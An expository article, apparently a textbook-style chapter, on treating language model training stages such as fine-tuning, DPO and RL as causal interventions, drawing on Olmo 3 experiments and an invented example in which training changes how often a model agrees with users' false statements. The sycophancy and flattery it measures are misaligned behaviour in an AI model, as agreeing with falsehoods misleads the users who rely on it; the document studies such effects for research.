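# Formalising a language model training stage as a causal intervention

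## Training stages and causal models: the background

Formalising a training stage as a causal intervention means writing down, in the notation of causal inference, what a developer changed by training a language model in a certain way, and what the model would have done otherwise. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust in stages during training. A training stage is a block of weight updates made with one recipe, which covers everything the developer sets: the data or environment, the objective, the optimiser, the learning rate and the number of steps. A checkpoint is the saved weights at any one point in training.

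People often claim that a training stage caused a behaviour, for instance that preference training made a model flatter its users. Such a claim compares a model that exists with one that may never have existed. Causal inference has tools for this kind of comparison, most of which statisticians built for uses such as medical treatments and crop trials. Training is a slightly awkward fit for these tools because each stage updates weights that earlier stages have already shaped.

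### What each stage takes in and changes

Olmo 3 is a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe every training stage and release the data, code and checkpoints for each, whereas many developers release a model's final weights but not its training data. The description below follows Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

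**Pretraining** comes first and uses by far the most data. The model reads text and learns to predict each next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective, which training tries to make as large as possible. With $w$ for the weights and $D$ for the collection of texts, it is

$$J(w)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_w(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right]$$

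Pretraining adjusts the weights so that each token $x_t$ in a text $x$ from the collection gets a high probability given the tokens before it. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other sources. Two shorter stages then continued the training on other data. Midtraining used 100 billion tokens with a large share of mathematics, code and question answering, and a long-context extension used 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the size of the model, to help it handle long documents. The team deliberately put instructions and reasoning traces into the midtraining data, so any claim that a later stage taught Olmo 3 to follow instructions has to account for the instructions it had already seen.

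**Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but only on the response tokens. Training raises $\sum_t \log P_w(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 2.27 million such examples, and two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the responses. The team tried several learning rates, scored the resulting checkpoints and took a weighted average of two of them. A causal model that treats this stage as one uninterrupted run of updates leaves out the selection and averaging of checkpoints.

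**Preference training** uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the pairs (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to predict which response people prefer. The Olmo 3 team used 200,000 prompts. Qwen3 32B, a fairly strong model, wrote the better responses, and Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model from the same family, wrote the worse ones.

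A training stage should not be identified with its data, because the same kind of text can help or harm a model depending on how it is used. In one experiment, Ettinger and colleagues started from a development checkpoint with an average benchmark score of 70.3. They first ran more supervised fine-tuning on the better responses alone, and the score fell to 64.5. When they paired the same kind of responses with worse ones and used DPO, the score rose to 72.9.

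**Reinforcement learning** (RL) takes in prompts without responses. The model writes the responses itself and a scorer grades them. When the scorer is a fixed rule in place of a learned reward model, the method goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Olmo 3 mixes the two kinds of grading over about 105,000 prompts: a program checks mathematical answers and gives 1 or 0, test cases check code, and another language model grades open-ended chat on a scale from 0 to 1. For each prompt the model writes a group of responses, and response $i$ gets the advantage

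$$A_i=r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ the size of the group. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all the responses in a group earn the same reward, nothing can be learned from them and the team's software throws the group away.

This makes the training data partly a product of the model. The responses come from the current model or from a copy a few updates old. The choice of prompts can also depend on the model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team had the starting checkpoint answer every prompt eight times and dropped the prompts it solved more than 62.5% of the time. A developer can fix the pretraining data before the first update, but in RL the developer fixes a procedure, and the data it produces depend on the model being trained.

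### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and noise by its own equation, called its mechanism. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define one variable as a direct cause of another if changing only the first, with everything else held fixed, can change the result of the second's equation. Their models are deterministic. The noise terms below add randomness, as inputs that nothing else in the model determines.

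A small invented example has a large population of language models and three variables. $B$ is 1 if pretraining left a model strong and 0 if it left it weak. $T$ is 1 if the developer then put the model through a further training stage. $Y$ is the model's final benchmark score.

$$
\begin{aligned}
B &:= U_B \\
T &:= 1 \text{ if } U_T < 0.2+0.6B,\ \text{else } 0 \\
Y &:= 50+20B+5T+U_Y
\end{aligned}
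$$

The sign $:=$ means that the left side gets its value from the right side, not the reverse. $U_B$ is a fair coin flip, $U_T$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $U_Y$ is noise with an average of zero, and the three are independent. So half of the models are strong. Developers give the stage to 80% of the strong models and 20% of the weak ones, perhaps because they don't want to spend money on weak models. The stage itself adds 5 points to any model's score.

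A **hard intervention** sets a variable to a fixed value, which cuts it off from its usual causes. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for it is the do-operator, and $do(T=1)$ is an instruction to edit the model:

$$do(T=1):\quad \text{replace the equation for } T \text{ with } T:=1$$

The other two equations stay the same. Every model, strong or weak, now goes through the stage, and the average score is $50+20(0.5)+5=65$. Under $do(T=0)$ the average is 60, so the stage raises it by 5.

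A **soft intervention** replaces a variable's mechanism with another that may still depend on its causes. If $F_T$ is the old equation for $T$ and $I_T$ the new one,

$$F_T(B,U_T)\ \longrightarrow\ I_T(B,U_T)$$

and everything else again stays put. Suppose that developers loosen their policy and give the stage to all strong models and half of the weak ones, so that $T:=1$ if $U_T<0.5+0.5B$. The strength of a model still affects whether it gets the stage, only by a different rule. The share of models with the stage goes from 50% to 75%, and the average score from 62.5 to 63.75. As Geiger and colleagues point out, a hard intervention is just a soft one whose new equation is a constant. The label belongs to an intervention on a given variable, and one event can be hard on one variable and soft on another.

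**Potential outcomes** are a second notation for the same territory. Jerzy Neyman introduced the idea in 1923, and Donald Rubin turned it into a general language for causal questions in the 1970s. The potential outcome $Y_i(t)$ is the score that model $i$ would get under treatment $t$, whether or not it received that treatment. The score one observes is

$$Y_i=T_i\,Y_i(1)+(1-T_i)\,Y_i(0)$$

which is a compact way of writing that a model with the stage reveals $Y_i(1)$ and a model without it reveals $Y_i(0)$. Take a strong model whose noise term happens to be −3. Its two potential outcomes are 72 and 67. Whoever has only the finished model sees one of these numbers and has to infer the other.

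The two notations are compatible, since $Y_i(0)$ can be computed from a structural causal model by keeping model $i$'s own noise terms, applying $do(T=0)$ and recalculating $Y$. Keeping the noise terms makes the result specific to model $i$ rather than a population average, as needed for a claim that a stage caused that particular model's behaviour.

### Seeing a stage and making it happen

Now suppose that somebody knows none of these equations and simply collects scores. The models that went through the stage average $50+20(0.8)+5=71$, since 80% of them are strong. The models that did not average $50+20(0.2)=54$. The gap is 17 points, more than three times what the stage is worth. The other 12 points come from pretraining. Strong models score higher and also get the stage more often, so seeing that a model had the stage is evidence that it was strong to begin with. In symbols,

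$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid T=0]=17,\qquad \mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(T=1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(T=0)]=5$$

$B$ is a confounder, meaning a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. Making a model go through the stage removes this confounding, because $B$ then has no influence on whether the model goes through it.

This mistake is easy to make with public model releases. The model card *OLMo Hybrid 7B* lists a reasoning model after each of SFT, DPO and RLVR for Olmo 3, but only after SFT for Olmo Hybrid, a newer model with a different architecture. Comparing the hybrid reasoning model with the final Olmo 3 one to estimate the effect of DPO and RLVR would attribute to those stages any effects of the differences in architecture and pretraining. Those effects may well be large. *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, an Interconnects newsletter article from inside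 the project, reports that applying the Olmo 3 recipe to the hybrid base model gave clear gains in knowledge and clear losses in extended reasoning relative to Olmo 3, for reasons the team could only guess at.

In an experiment, researchers choose which models go through the stage. *SPT* (2026) started with one small base model of 360 million parameters and compared three conditions: no midtraining, midtraining on one corpus, and midtraining on another. The later RLVR stage used the same settings in all three. Because the base model was the same in every condition, it could not have influenced which conditions got midtraining.

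Ettinger and colleagues did something similar with two stages at once. They started from the SFT checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think and trained it with and without DPO, and with and without 1,000 steps of RL. The average scores over ten benchmarks were:

| | Without RL | With RL |
|---|---|---|
| Without DPO | 70.1 | 71.9 |
| With DPO | 72.7 | 74.1 |

Ordinary training fills only three of these four cells: 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after DPO and 74.1 after RL. To get the fourth, 71.9, the researchers had to go back to the SFT checkpoint and run RL from there. Without that run, they could not have determined that skipping DPO lowers the final model's score by 2.2 points.

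The figure deserves some caution because each cell comes from a single run. The researchers also filtered the RL prompts separately for each starting point, so the two RL runs differed in their prompts as well as their starting weights. They report that the model without DPO did about equally well with either set of prompts, which suggests that the filter mattered little here. Results on individual benchmarks are less consistent. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, RL raised the score from 48.6 to 50.2 after DPO but lowered it from 45.8 to 42.7 without DPO. If this difference is real, the effect of RL on GPQA depends on the starting point. It may be partly noise, since GPQA scores varied more between repeated evaluations than scores on any other benchmark the team measured, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points.

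A developer can copy a checkpoint, apply a training stage to one copy and leave the other alone, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. The developer can then observe both potential outcomes, apart from the randomness of training itself. But rerunning training can take a lot of compute. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, pretraining and the two stages that continue it took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 GPUs, and everything after that took about nine days. The four-way comparison above used the smaller model. Outsiders who have only a model's final weights cannot rerun any of its training. So people who ask what would have happened without a stage often have to rely on one run and their own assumptions.

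### The running example

The following example is invented, and simple enough to work through by hand. A developer trains one language model in three stages: pretraining, then stage A, which is supervised fine-tuning, then stage B, which is preference training. The behaviour of interest is how often the model agrees when a user asserts something false. Let $p$ be the probability that it agrees and $\theta$ the log-odds of agreement, so that

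$$\theta=\log\frac{p}{1-p},\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

Log-odds are convenient because they can take any value, whereas a probability gets stuck at 0 and 1. At $\theta=0$ the model is as likely to agree as not. A positive $\theta$ means that it agrees more often than not, and a negative one that it agrees less than half of the time. The developer measures the model after each stage:

| Checkpoint | $\theta$ | $p$ |
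|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 0 | 0.500 |
| After stage A (supervised fine-tuning) | 1 | 0.731 |
| After stage B (preference training) | −0.5 | 0.378 |

We assume the measurements are exact, so that measurement error cannot explain any disagreement between two causal models of this run. A real study would estimate $p$ from a finite number of test questions, with some error.

Let $p(a,b)$ be the potential outcome when the developer runs (1) or skips (0) each stage. The three checkpoints give three of the four values, $p(0,0)=0.500$, $p(1,0)=0.731$ and $p(1,1)=0.378$, provided that the developer would have run the earlier stages in the same way with no later ones planned. The value of $p(0,1)$ is missing, as the 71.9 would have been for Olmo 3 if nobody had gone back and trained the extra branch.

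The value $p$ would have had if stage A had been skipped depends on how the result of stage B varies with its starting point. In the run, we observe stage B only on a model at $\theta=1$, never on one at $\theta=0$.

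## Stating the question: the effect of a stage compared with what

"Supervised fine-tuning made the model agree more" can fairly be read as a claim about the model straight after stage A or at the end of training, and only the second reading depends on the missing value $p(0,1)$. Straight after stage A, agreement with false statements had risen from 0.500 to 0.731, so the effect at that point was an increase of 0.231. At the end of training, the effect of stage A is 0.378 minus $p(0,1)$, which nobody has observed, so it could have either sign.

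"The effect of RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) has the same problem. The phrase has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the alternative to the stage, the unit (one particular training run, or the average over many), the outcome and its scale, and the time of measurement. The scale matters even when the outcome is agreed. Suppose a stage lowers the log-odds of agreement, $\theta$, by 1.5 wherever a model starts. The probability of agreement then falls by 0.353 (from 0.731 to 0.378) for a model that starts at $\theta=1$, and by 0.318 (from 0.500 to 0.182) for one that starts at $\theta=0$. Two people can disagree about whether the stage affects these models equally just because one uses log-odds and the other uses probabilities.

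### A definition of the stage effect

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, build their definition on potential outcomes. The effect of a stage on an outcome $Y$ is the potential outcome with the stage minus the one without it:

$$\tau=Y(1)-Y(0)$$

To apply this to training, they write $S$ for the set of update steps in the stage, $K$ for the end of training and $\gamma(x,w)$ for the behaviour of a model with weights $w$ on a test input $x$. In their experiments $\gamma$ is a log-likelihood. The effect of the stage is then

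$$\tau_{K,S}=\gamma(x,w_K)-\gamma\big(x,w_K(0_S)\big)$$

Here $w_K$ are the final weights of the actual run, and $w_K(0_S)$ are the final weights of a run that skips only the steps in $S$. Anyone with the finished model can measure the first term, but the second requires retraining or an approximation, such as the estimator that Zhang and colleagues derive.

This definition specifies all four points. The alternative is the same training without the updates in $S$, the unit is one particular run, the outcome is $\gamma$ on the input $x$, and the time is the end of training. Replacing $K$ with the last step of the stage gives the immediate effect, which was 0.231 for stage A. A stage can be as large as pretraining or as small as one batch of data, so the choice of $S$ also determines how fine-grained the question is.

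### Two ways to skip a stage

Even "the same training without the stage" leaves something open, because an update inherits more than weights from the updates before it. Many optimisers keep momentum, a decaying sum of past gradients, and a schedule usually lowers the learning rate as training goes on. Leaving out weight decay, the update rule in Zhang and colleagues is

$$v_{k+1}=\mu v_k+G_k,\qquad w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta_k v_{k+1}$$

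where $G_k$ is the gradient at step $k$, $v_k$ the momentum, $\mu$ the share of it that survives each step, and $\eta_k$ the learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues skipped stages in two ways when they retrained models to check their estimates. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on upright handwritten digits, then on digits rotated by 45 degrees, then by 90 degrees. To skip one of these stages, they went back to the checkpoint before it and ran the later stages from there, with fresh momentum and a fresh schedule. In other experiments, a stage was only one or a few steps, such as the single step that showed the model its only example of the digit 4. To skip such a stage, they kept the original training loop and left out only those updates. The schedule continued as before, and momentum kept the value it had before the skipped steps.

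These protocols can give different answers. For example, a run might have 100 updates, with stage A as the first 50, stage B as the last 50, and a learning rate that falls linearly from 0.10 to 0. If the schedule still advances through stage A's skipped updates, stage B gets the same learning rates as in the actual run, 0.025 on average. If stage B restarts with its own schedule from 0.10 to 0, the average is 0.05, and the same gradients move the weights about twice as far. Some of the apparent effect of skipping stage A would then come from the higher learning rates in stage B. Inherited momentum probably matters less in a long stage, since at a typical $\mu$ of 0.9 less than 1% of it is left after 50 updates.

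The restart protocol fits the question of what a developer would have got by leaving the stage out of the pipeline. If the question is instead what certain updates contributed to a run, with every other step kept in its original place, skipping steps inside the loop fits better. The two protocols coincide if each stage of the original run began with fresh momentum and its own schedule. If the run carried one schedule across the boundary, a restart removes the earlier stage and also changes the recipe of the later one.

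### Alternatives other than skipping

A stage can be compared with alternatives other than skipping it. In the Olmo 3 experiment that compared DPO with more supervised fine-tuning on the better responses, DPO scored 2.6 points higher than stopping before the stage and 8.4 points higher than the fine-tuning. The first difference helps a developer decide whether to run the stage at all. The second comes from changing one part of the recipe, so it is better evidence of how much DPO gains from contrasting the better responses with worse ones.

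A third option is to keep the stage and replace its data with neutral data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained models on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They varied the share of training examples that gave one group's answer, and scored each finished model from 0 to 1 by how often it sided with that group, with 0.5 as an even split. They point out that researchers cannot separate the effect of the current stage from effects inherited from earlier ones by studying only one sequence of stages. Skipping the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, was impractical because it taught the models to answer with an option number, which the scoring required. In the main experiments, they therefore used a balanced corpus for every stage before the last, which left most models close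 to 0.5.

Comparing a stage with no stage can give a very different result from comparing it with a neutral version of that stage. Liu and colleagues also took eleven checkpoints of one model, with scores from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each of them further. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on a roughly balanced corpus brought all of them to an even split, while a balanced round of DPO left them near where they had started. Suppose a model at 0.99 gets a second round of fine-tuning on one-sided data and stays at 0.99. That round had no effect on the score compared with skipping it, but raised the score by about 0.49 compared with a balanced round. For DPO, the two comparisons would give nearly the same result, because a balanced round barely changes the score.

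"Neutral" needs its own definition. In the running example, a neutral stage A might leave out every prompt in which a user asserts something false, or it might keep those prompts and have half of the responses correct the user. The model could well end up with a different $p$ in each case.

### Retraining and further training

All of these comparisons require somebody to rerun part of the training. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, ask what remains possible for people who have only the finished model and the training data. Whoever has the training algorithm can leave an example out, retrain and measure how much the example contributed. Without the algorithm there is no way to go back, so Wei and colleagues change the question to how sensitive the finished model is to the example. Their standard for measuring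 this is to train the finished model further:

$$a_i=\mathbb{E}_\xi\Big[g\big(w_f+\Delta w(D_{-i},\xi)\big)-g\big(w_f+\Delta w(D,\xi)\big)\Big]$$

Here $w_f$ is the finished weights, $g$ is the behaviour of interest, and $\Delta w$ is the change that further training makes to the weights. $D$ is the full data, $D_{-i}$ is the data without example $i$, and $\xi$ is the randomness of training, such as the order of the examples.

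The second term is there because a finished model has usually not converged, so more training on the old data would move it anyway. In the running example, suppose further training on all the data takes the model from $\theta=-0.5$ to $-0.7$, and further training without one example takes it to $-0.9$. The total change without the example is $-0.4$, but $-0.2$ of that would have happened anyway, so the model's sensitivity to leaving out the example is $-0.2$. The expectation averages over data orders so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them.

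Sensitivity is not a reliable measure of contribution. A model that has already absorbed all of stage A's data might barely change when trained on it again, even if stage A is the reason it behaves as it does. And if stage B wiped out everything stage A did, the finished model could still change a lot when trained on the same data again. Further training on stage A's data therefore cannot supply the missing $p(0,1)$. It measures how the finished model responds to that data, which may be more useful to someone deciding whether to fine-tune the model.

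### One run or the average over seeds

A developer who reruns a stage with an unchanged recipe will not get exactly the same model. The random seed fixes choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data, and the outcome depends on it. With $s$ for the seed, there is an effect for each run and an average over runs:

$$\tau(s)=Y(1,s)-Y(0,s),\qquad \bar\tau=\mathbb{E}_s[\tau(s)]$$

We need the first to explain why a particular model behaves as it does, and the second to predict what a recipe will do next time.

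*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) provides an early measurement of the difference. The researchers trained 25 copies of the language model BERT with different seeds. On top of each copy they built a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, and they measured how closely its gender bias followed the real gender balance of 60 occupations. Accuracy varied little between seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. They then trained each copy for 50,000 more steps on text with the gendered pronouns swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.261, and the treated copies ranged from 0.0 to 0.4. Someone who compared only an untreated copy at 0.1 with a treated copy from another seed at 0.4 would have concluded that the treatment makes bias worse.

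Sellam and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing each treated copy with the untreated copy it was trained from. The correlation fell for most seeds but apparently not for all, so the average effect is well supported but does not establish what the treatment did to any single copy. They also trained 25 models on the altered text from the start, which lowered the correlation by a further 0.064, but this difference was not statistically significant. It is therefore unclear whether retraining from scratch gives a different answer from continued training for this behaviour.

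How much the seed matters depends heavily on the outcome being measured. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. It describes language modelling as largely stable, and average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs at the largest size whose performance dropped suddenly. But runs agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The seed therefore matters much more to a question about why a model gave a particular answer than to one about its benchmark score. It may matter less for larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that late in training, predictions from different seeds became more similar again in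 larger models but not in smaller ones.

Later stages add their own variation. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports five fine-tuning runs per setting, and in the most extreme case the same recipe could give a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness over the base model in every case, so a single run would have shown the direction of the effect but given an unreliable estimate of its size. Repeating runs with different seeds is rare because it takes so many resources, according to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which used only three seeds.

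The spread across repeated runs also depends on which random choices differ between them. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated its last training stage with three seeds from one shared checkpoint and got accuracies of 0.692, 0.677 and 0.672, but cautions that this spread does not cover the whole pipeline. Likewise, rerunning stage B from the same stage A checkpoint would measure the variation from stage B but not from stage A.

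Retraining does not quite give $\tau(s)$ either. *GUDA* (Murata, Takida and colleagues, 2026) measures the influence of a group of images on an image generator by comparing the full model with one trained without that group. It uses "counterfactual" at the level of models and does not claim a unit-level counterfactual in a structural causal model. A unit-level counterfactual requires holding all the noise of the actual run fixed, which retraining cannot do. A developer can reuse the initial weights, but removing a group of images changes the contents of later batches, even with the same seed, so the retrained model is partly a new random draw.

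Skipping a whole stage is a somewhat easier case. A developer who keeps the pretraining checkpoint can run stage B with the same data in the same order, which holds most of its noise fixed. This doesn't work with reinforcement learning, because a different starting model writes different responses. The average effect can still be estimated without matched runs, since $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(0)]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[Y(1)-Y(0)]$. Measuring how much the effect varies from run to run is harder, because it requires matched pairs.

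### One label, many treatments

"RLHF" is also the name of many recipes. Developers choose different raters, instructions, prompts, reward models and numbers of steps, and each choice can change what the model learns. Epidemiologists know the problem as multiple versions of treatment. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, illustrate it with a hospital that has three surgeons. To write $Y(1)$ for a patient's outcome under surgery is to assume that it makes no difference who operates. If it does make a difference, one has to write $Y(a,k)$ for the outcome under treatment $a$ in version $k$. The version is safe to ignore only if

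$$Y_j(a,k)=Y_j(a,k')\quad\text{for every individual } j \text{ and all versions } k,k' \text{ of treatment } a$$

This can hold for one outcome but not another. Models trained on ratings from two different groups of raters might write equally good code but differ greatly in how much they flatter users.

One remedy is to treat every version as its own treatment. Another is to average over the versions that people would in fact receive. That average is what matters to a patient who cannot choose the surgeon, but it depends on the mix of versions. Suppose that stage B in the running example used raters who reward corrections and lowered $p$ from 0.731 to 0.378, and that raters who reward agreement would have raised it to 0.850. The effects are $-0.353$ and $+0.119$. If half of all developers use each kind of rater, preference training lowers agreement by 0.117 on average. If 80% use raters who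 reward agreement, it raises agreement by 0.025 on average. The claim "preference training reduces sycophancy" is therefore true for the first mix and false for the second, even though the two recipes are the same in both.

For a claim about one finished model, the treated condition is the training recipe the developer used, even if outsiders don't know the details. The untreated condition is harder to define. For surgery, it may simply be no surgery, but "without RLHF" could mean no further training, a neutral version of the stage, or more supervised fine-tuning.

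One can take the demand for precision too far. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* notes that a treatment typically comes in many variations at some level of detail, so no description will ever be complete. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* disputes the argument by the epidemiologists Hernán and Taubman that the effect of having a body mass index of 20 is ill defined because exercise and liposuction could both produce it and differ in their effects on mortality. It objects that by this standard nobody could study obesity as a cause. That objection has some force for states of a model, such as being sycophantic, which many kinds of training could produce. It has much less force for training stages, because a developer chooses the recipe and can describe it in enough detail that whatever is left out should not matter for the outcome in question.

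### A template for the question

A well-posed question about a stage has this form: in [unit], by how much does [outcome], measured at [time], differ between training with [the stage as run] and training with [the alternative], if the later stages run [in this way]? For stage A in the running example, the answer is $p(1,1)-p(0,1)=0.378-p(0,1)$, and the question reads:

*In this developer's run, by how much does the probability of agreeing with a false statement, measured after stage B, differ between training with stage A as it happened and training without it, if stage B starts from the pretraining checkpoint with the same recipe and seed, fresh momentum and a fresh schedule?*

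## Choosing the variables: data, objective, weights or behaviour

Putting that question into a causal model requires choosing the variables. "Stage A" could stand for the examples the developer used, the loss they minimised, the resulting change in the weights, or the change in how the model treats false statements. Causal theory gives little help with this choice. Cohen (2022) complains in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI* that existing frameworks offer no guidance on which variables to pick or which physical actions count as interventions on them.

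### Tests for a variable

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) advise making it fully clear how to measure and set each variable, since otherwise its causal relations to other variables are ill defined. They also advise that a variable's values cover every possible case without overlapping. A variable "objective" with the values "supervised" and "preference" fails this test if developers sometimes add the two losses together, because such a run has either both values or neither.

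Variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. Suppose every response in stage A either agrees with the user or corrects them. The shares of agreeing and correcting responses then add up to 1, so nobody can set both to 0.7. The effect of changing one share while holding the other fixed is therefore undefined, and a causal model should include only one of them.

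The action that sets the variable matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists the philosopher James Woodward's conditions for an action $I$ to count as an intervention on $X$ with respect to an outcome $Y$:

- $I$ alone determines the value of $X$.
- $I$ does not affect $Y$ by a route that bypasses $X$.
- Nothing that causes $I$ affects $Y$ by such a route either.
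- $I$ leaves the other causes of $Y$ as they were, apart from any that lie on the path from $I$ through $X$ to $Y$.

A placebo effect bypasses $X$, so a useless drug can seem to work if patients recover because somebody treated them. Similarly, a developer who switches to cleaner data and lowers the learning rate at the same time has not intervened on the data alone. Because the conditions are defined relative to $Y$, the same action can be an intervention with respect to benchmark scores but not with respect to flattery.

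The four candidates fit together as follows, with the rest of the recipe held fixed:

$$W_k := F(W_{k-1},D_k,J_k,U_k),\qquad Y_k := h(W_k,x)$$

$W_k$ denotes the weights after stage $k$, $D_k$ and $J_k$ are that stage's data and objective, and $U_k$ is its randomness. The function $h$ runs the model on test prompts $x$ and computes the behaviour of interest, such as the probability of agreeing with a false statement.

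### Data

The developer can set the data for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Outsiders with enough compute can too if the original data and code are public, as they are for Olmo 3. In reinforcement learning, the developer sets only the prompts, and the model generates the responses.

Data are easy to measure, but changing them without changing anything else takes care. Deleting examples from a stage also shortens it, unless other data replace them. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) includes experiments with and without replacement. It uses "oracle" models that never saw a certain kind of data as a standard for methods that make a model forget. In the language experiment, the ordinary model trained on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, and the oracle trained on 1 billion tokens of English alone. The oracle therefore had no Korean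 but also half as much training, which would confound any estimate of how the Korean text affected the model's English. In the arithmetic experiment, both models trained for 1,000 steps, and extra English text replaced the multiplication and division problems in the oracle's data. This kept the amount of training the same, though the extra text may have effects of its own.

With such a replacement, a developer can conclude that swapping one set of examples for another lowers $p$ by a certain amount in this recipe, starting from this checkpoint. The result doesn't establish that these examples make models agreeable in general, because the data variable leaves out how training uses them. The Olmo 3 comparison of DPO with further fine-tuning showed that how training uses examples can determine whether they help or harm.

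### Objective

The objective is the loss or reward function, which the developer sets. If two runs start from the same checkpoint, use the same prompts and differ only in the reward function, the difference in their behaviour is the effect of the reward function. This comparison does not show what goal the model acquired, because the objective does not specify how the model achieves a high score.

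*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which the rule a model learned in fine-tuning depended on its pretraining as well as on the objective. The researchers pretrained small language models on artificial strings of letters, with tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs, and then fine-tuned them to count the letter b. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could get every answer right either by counting the b's or by counting the a's and adding 1. Both rules gave the same loss. Models that had hardly ever counted b's in pretraining did well only on test strings with the same surplus of one, which suggests that they had learned the shortcut of counting a's. Models with more practice at counting b's avoided the shortcut,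 provided that some of the fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

Kenton and colleagues make a related point about goals. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, when those actions came to have different consequences. A reinforcement learning process usually passes this test, since training in a changed environment produces a different policy. The finished policy in general fails, because its weights no longer change. An experiment that varies the reward function is therefore evidence about the training process. To show that a finished model has a goal, one has to experiment on the finished model. (A language model that can read about the changed consequences in its prompt, and act on them, is a harder case.)

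Data and objective can overlap. In DPO, swapping the labels "better" and "worse" on every pair changes the data and also reverses what training rewards, so the labels should belong to only one of the two variables. A learned reward model raises a similar problem. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender system that maximises predicted clicks. If its developers built the predictor from past clicks, a change in how users react to recommendations also changes the system's objective, but a predictor built another way might not change. Likewise, "changing the objective" of preference training could mean editing the reward model directly, or hiring different raters and training a new one.

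### Weights

Anybody who has the weights can measure and set them. Geiger and colleagues note that researchers can do this with perfect precision in a neural network, but not in weather, brains or economies. Setting the weights doesn't require training, and the Olmo 3 team did it by averaging two checkpoints.

In a training stage, the developer sets the data and the objective, and the new weights follow from these and the previous weights. Loading a checkpoint sets the weights directly. Cohen observes that interventions on the same variable overwrite each other, while interventions on independent mechanisms can be applied in either order. Loading a second checkpoint overwrites the first, but running a training stage a second time builds on the first run. The order of stages can also matter, since running stage A before stage B can give a different model from running B before A.

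Past training affects a model's future only through the weights and the optimiser's memory. If two runs reach the same weights and the same optimiser memory, identical later stages will give the same distribution of results, however different the runs were before. But the weights don't show how they were produced. A researcher who changes some weights and sees the model stop agreeing with false statements learns what those weights do, but not which stage or which examples gave them their values.

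The weights are also a poor explanation, because nobody can read billions of numbers. Geiger and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to combine many small variables into a few "macrovariables", as meteorologists do with air pressure. The probability $p$ in the running example is a macrovariable.

### Behaviour

Behaviour is what most people care about, and it works well as an outcome. By measuring $p$ before and after stage B, the developer learns that agreement fell from 0.731 to 0.378. Behaviour is more problematic as a cause, for instance in the claim that a model will respond well to the next stage because it already corrects its users.

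Behaviour is by definition a function of the weights and the prompt, so it fails the test of logical independence if the causal model also includes the weights. It also can't be set directly. To lower $p$ from 0.731 to 0.378, a developer could fine-tune the language model on corrections, edit its weights, or add an instruction to its prompt. All three give the same measured behaviour. But if the next stage trains on prompts without the instruction, the model that was given the instruction starts that stage with its weights unchanged since stage A, at $\theta=1$.

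*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) analyses this kind of problem with an invented example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol consists of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. In the example, each is either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" if one is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 with high HDL and low LDL, but 0.8 with low HDL and high LDL. The effect of setting total cholesterol to medium is therefore indeterminate, and Spirtes and Scheines call the manipulation ambiguous.

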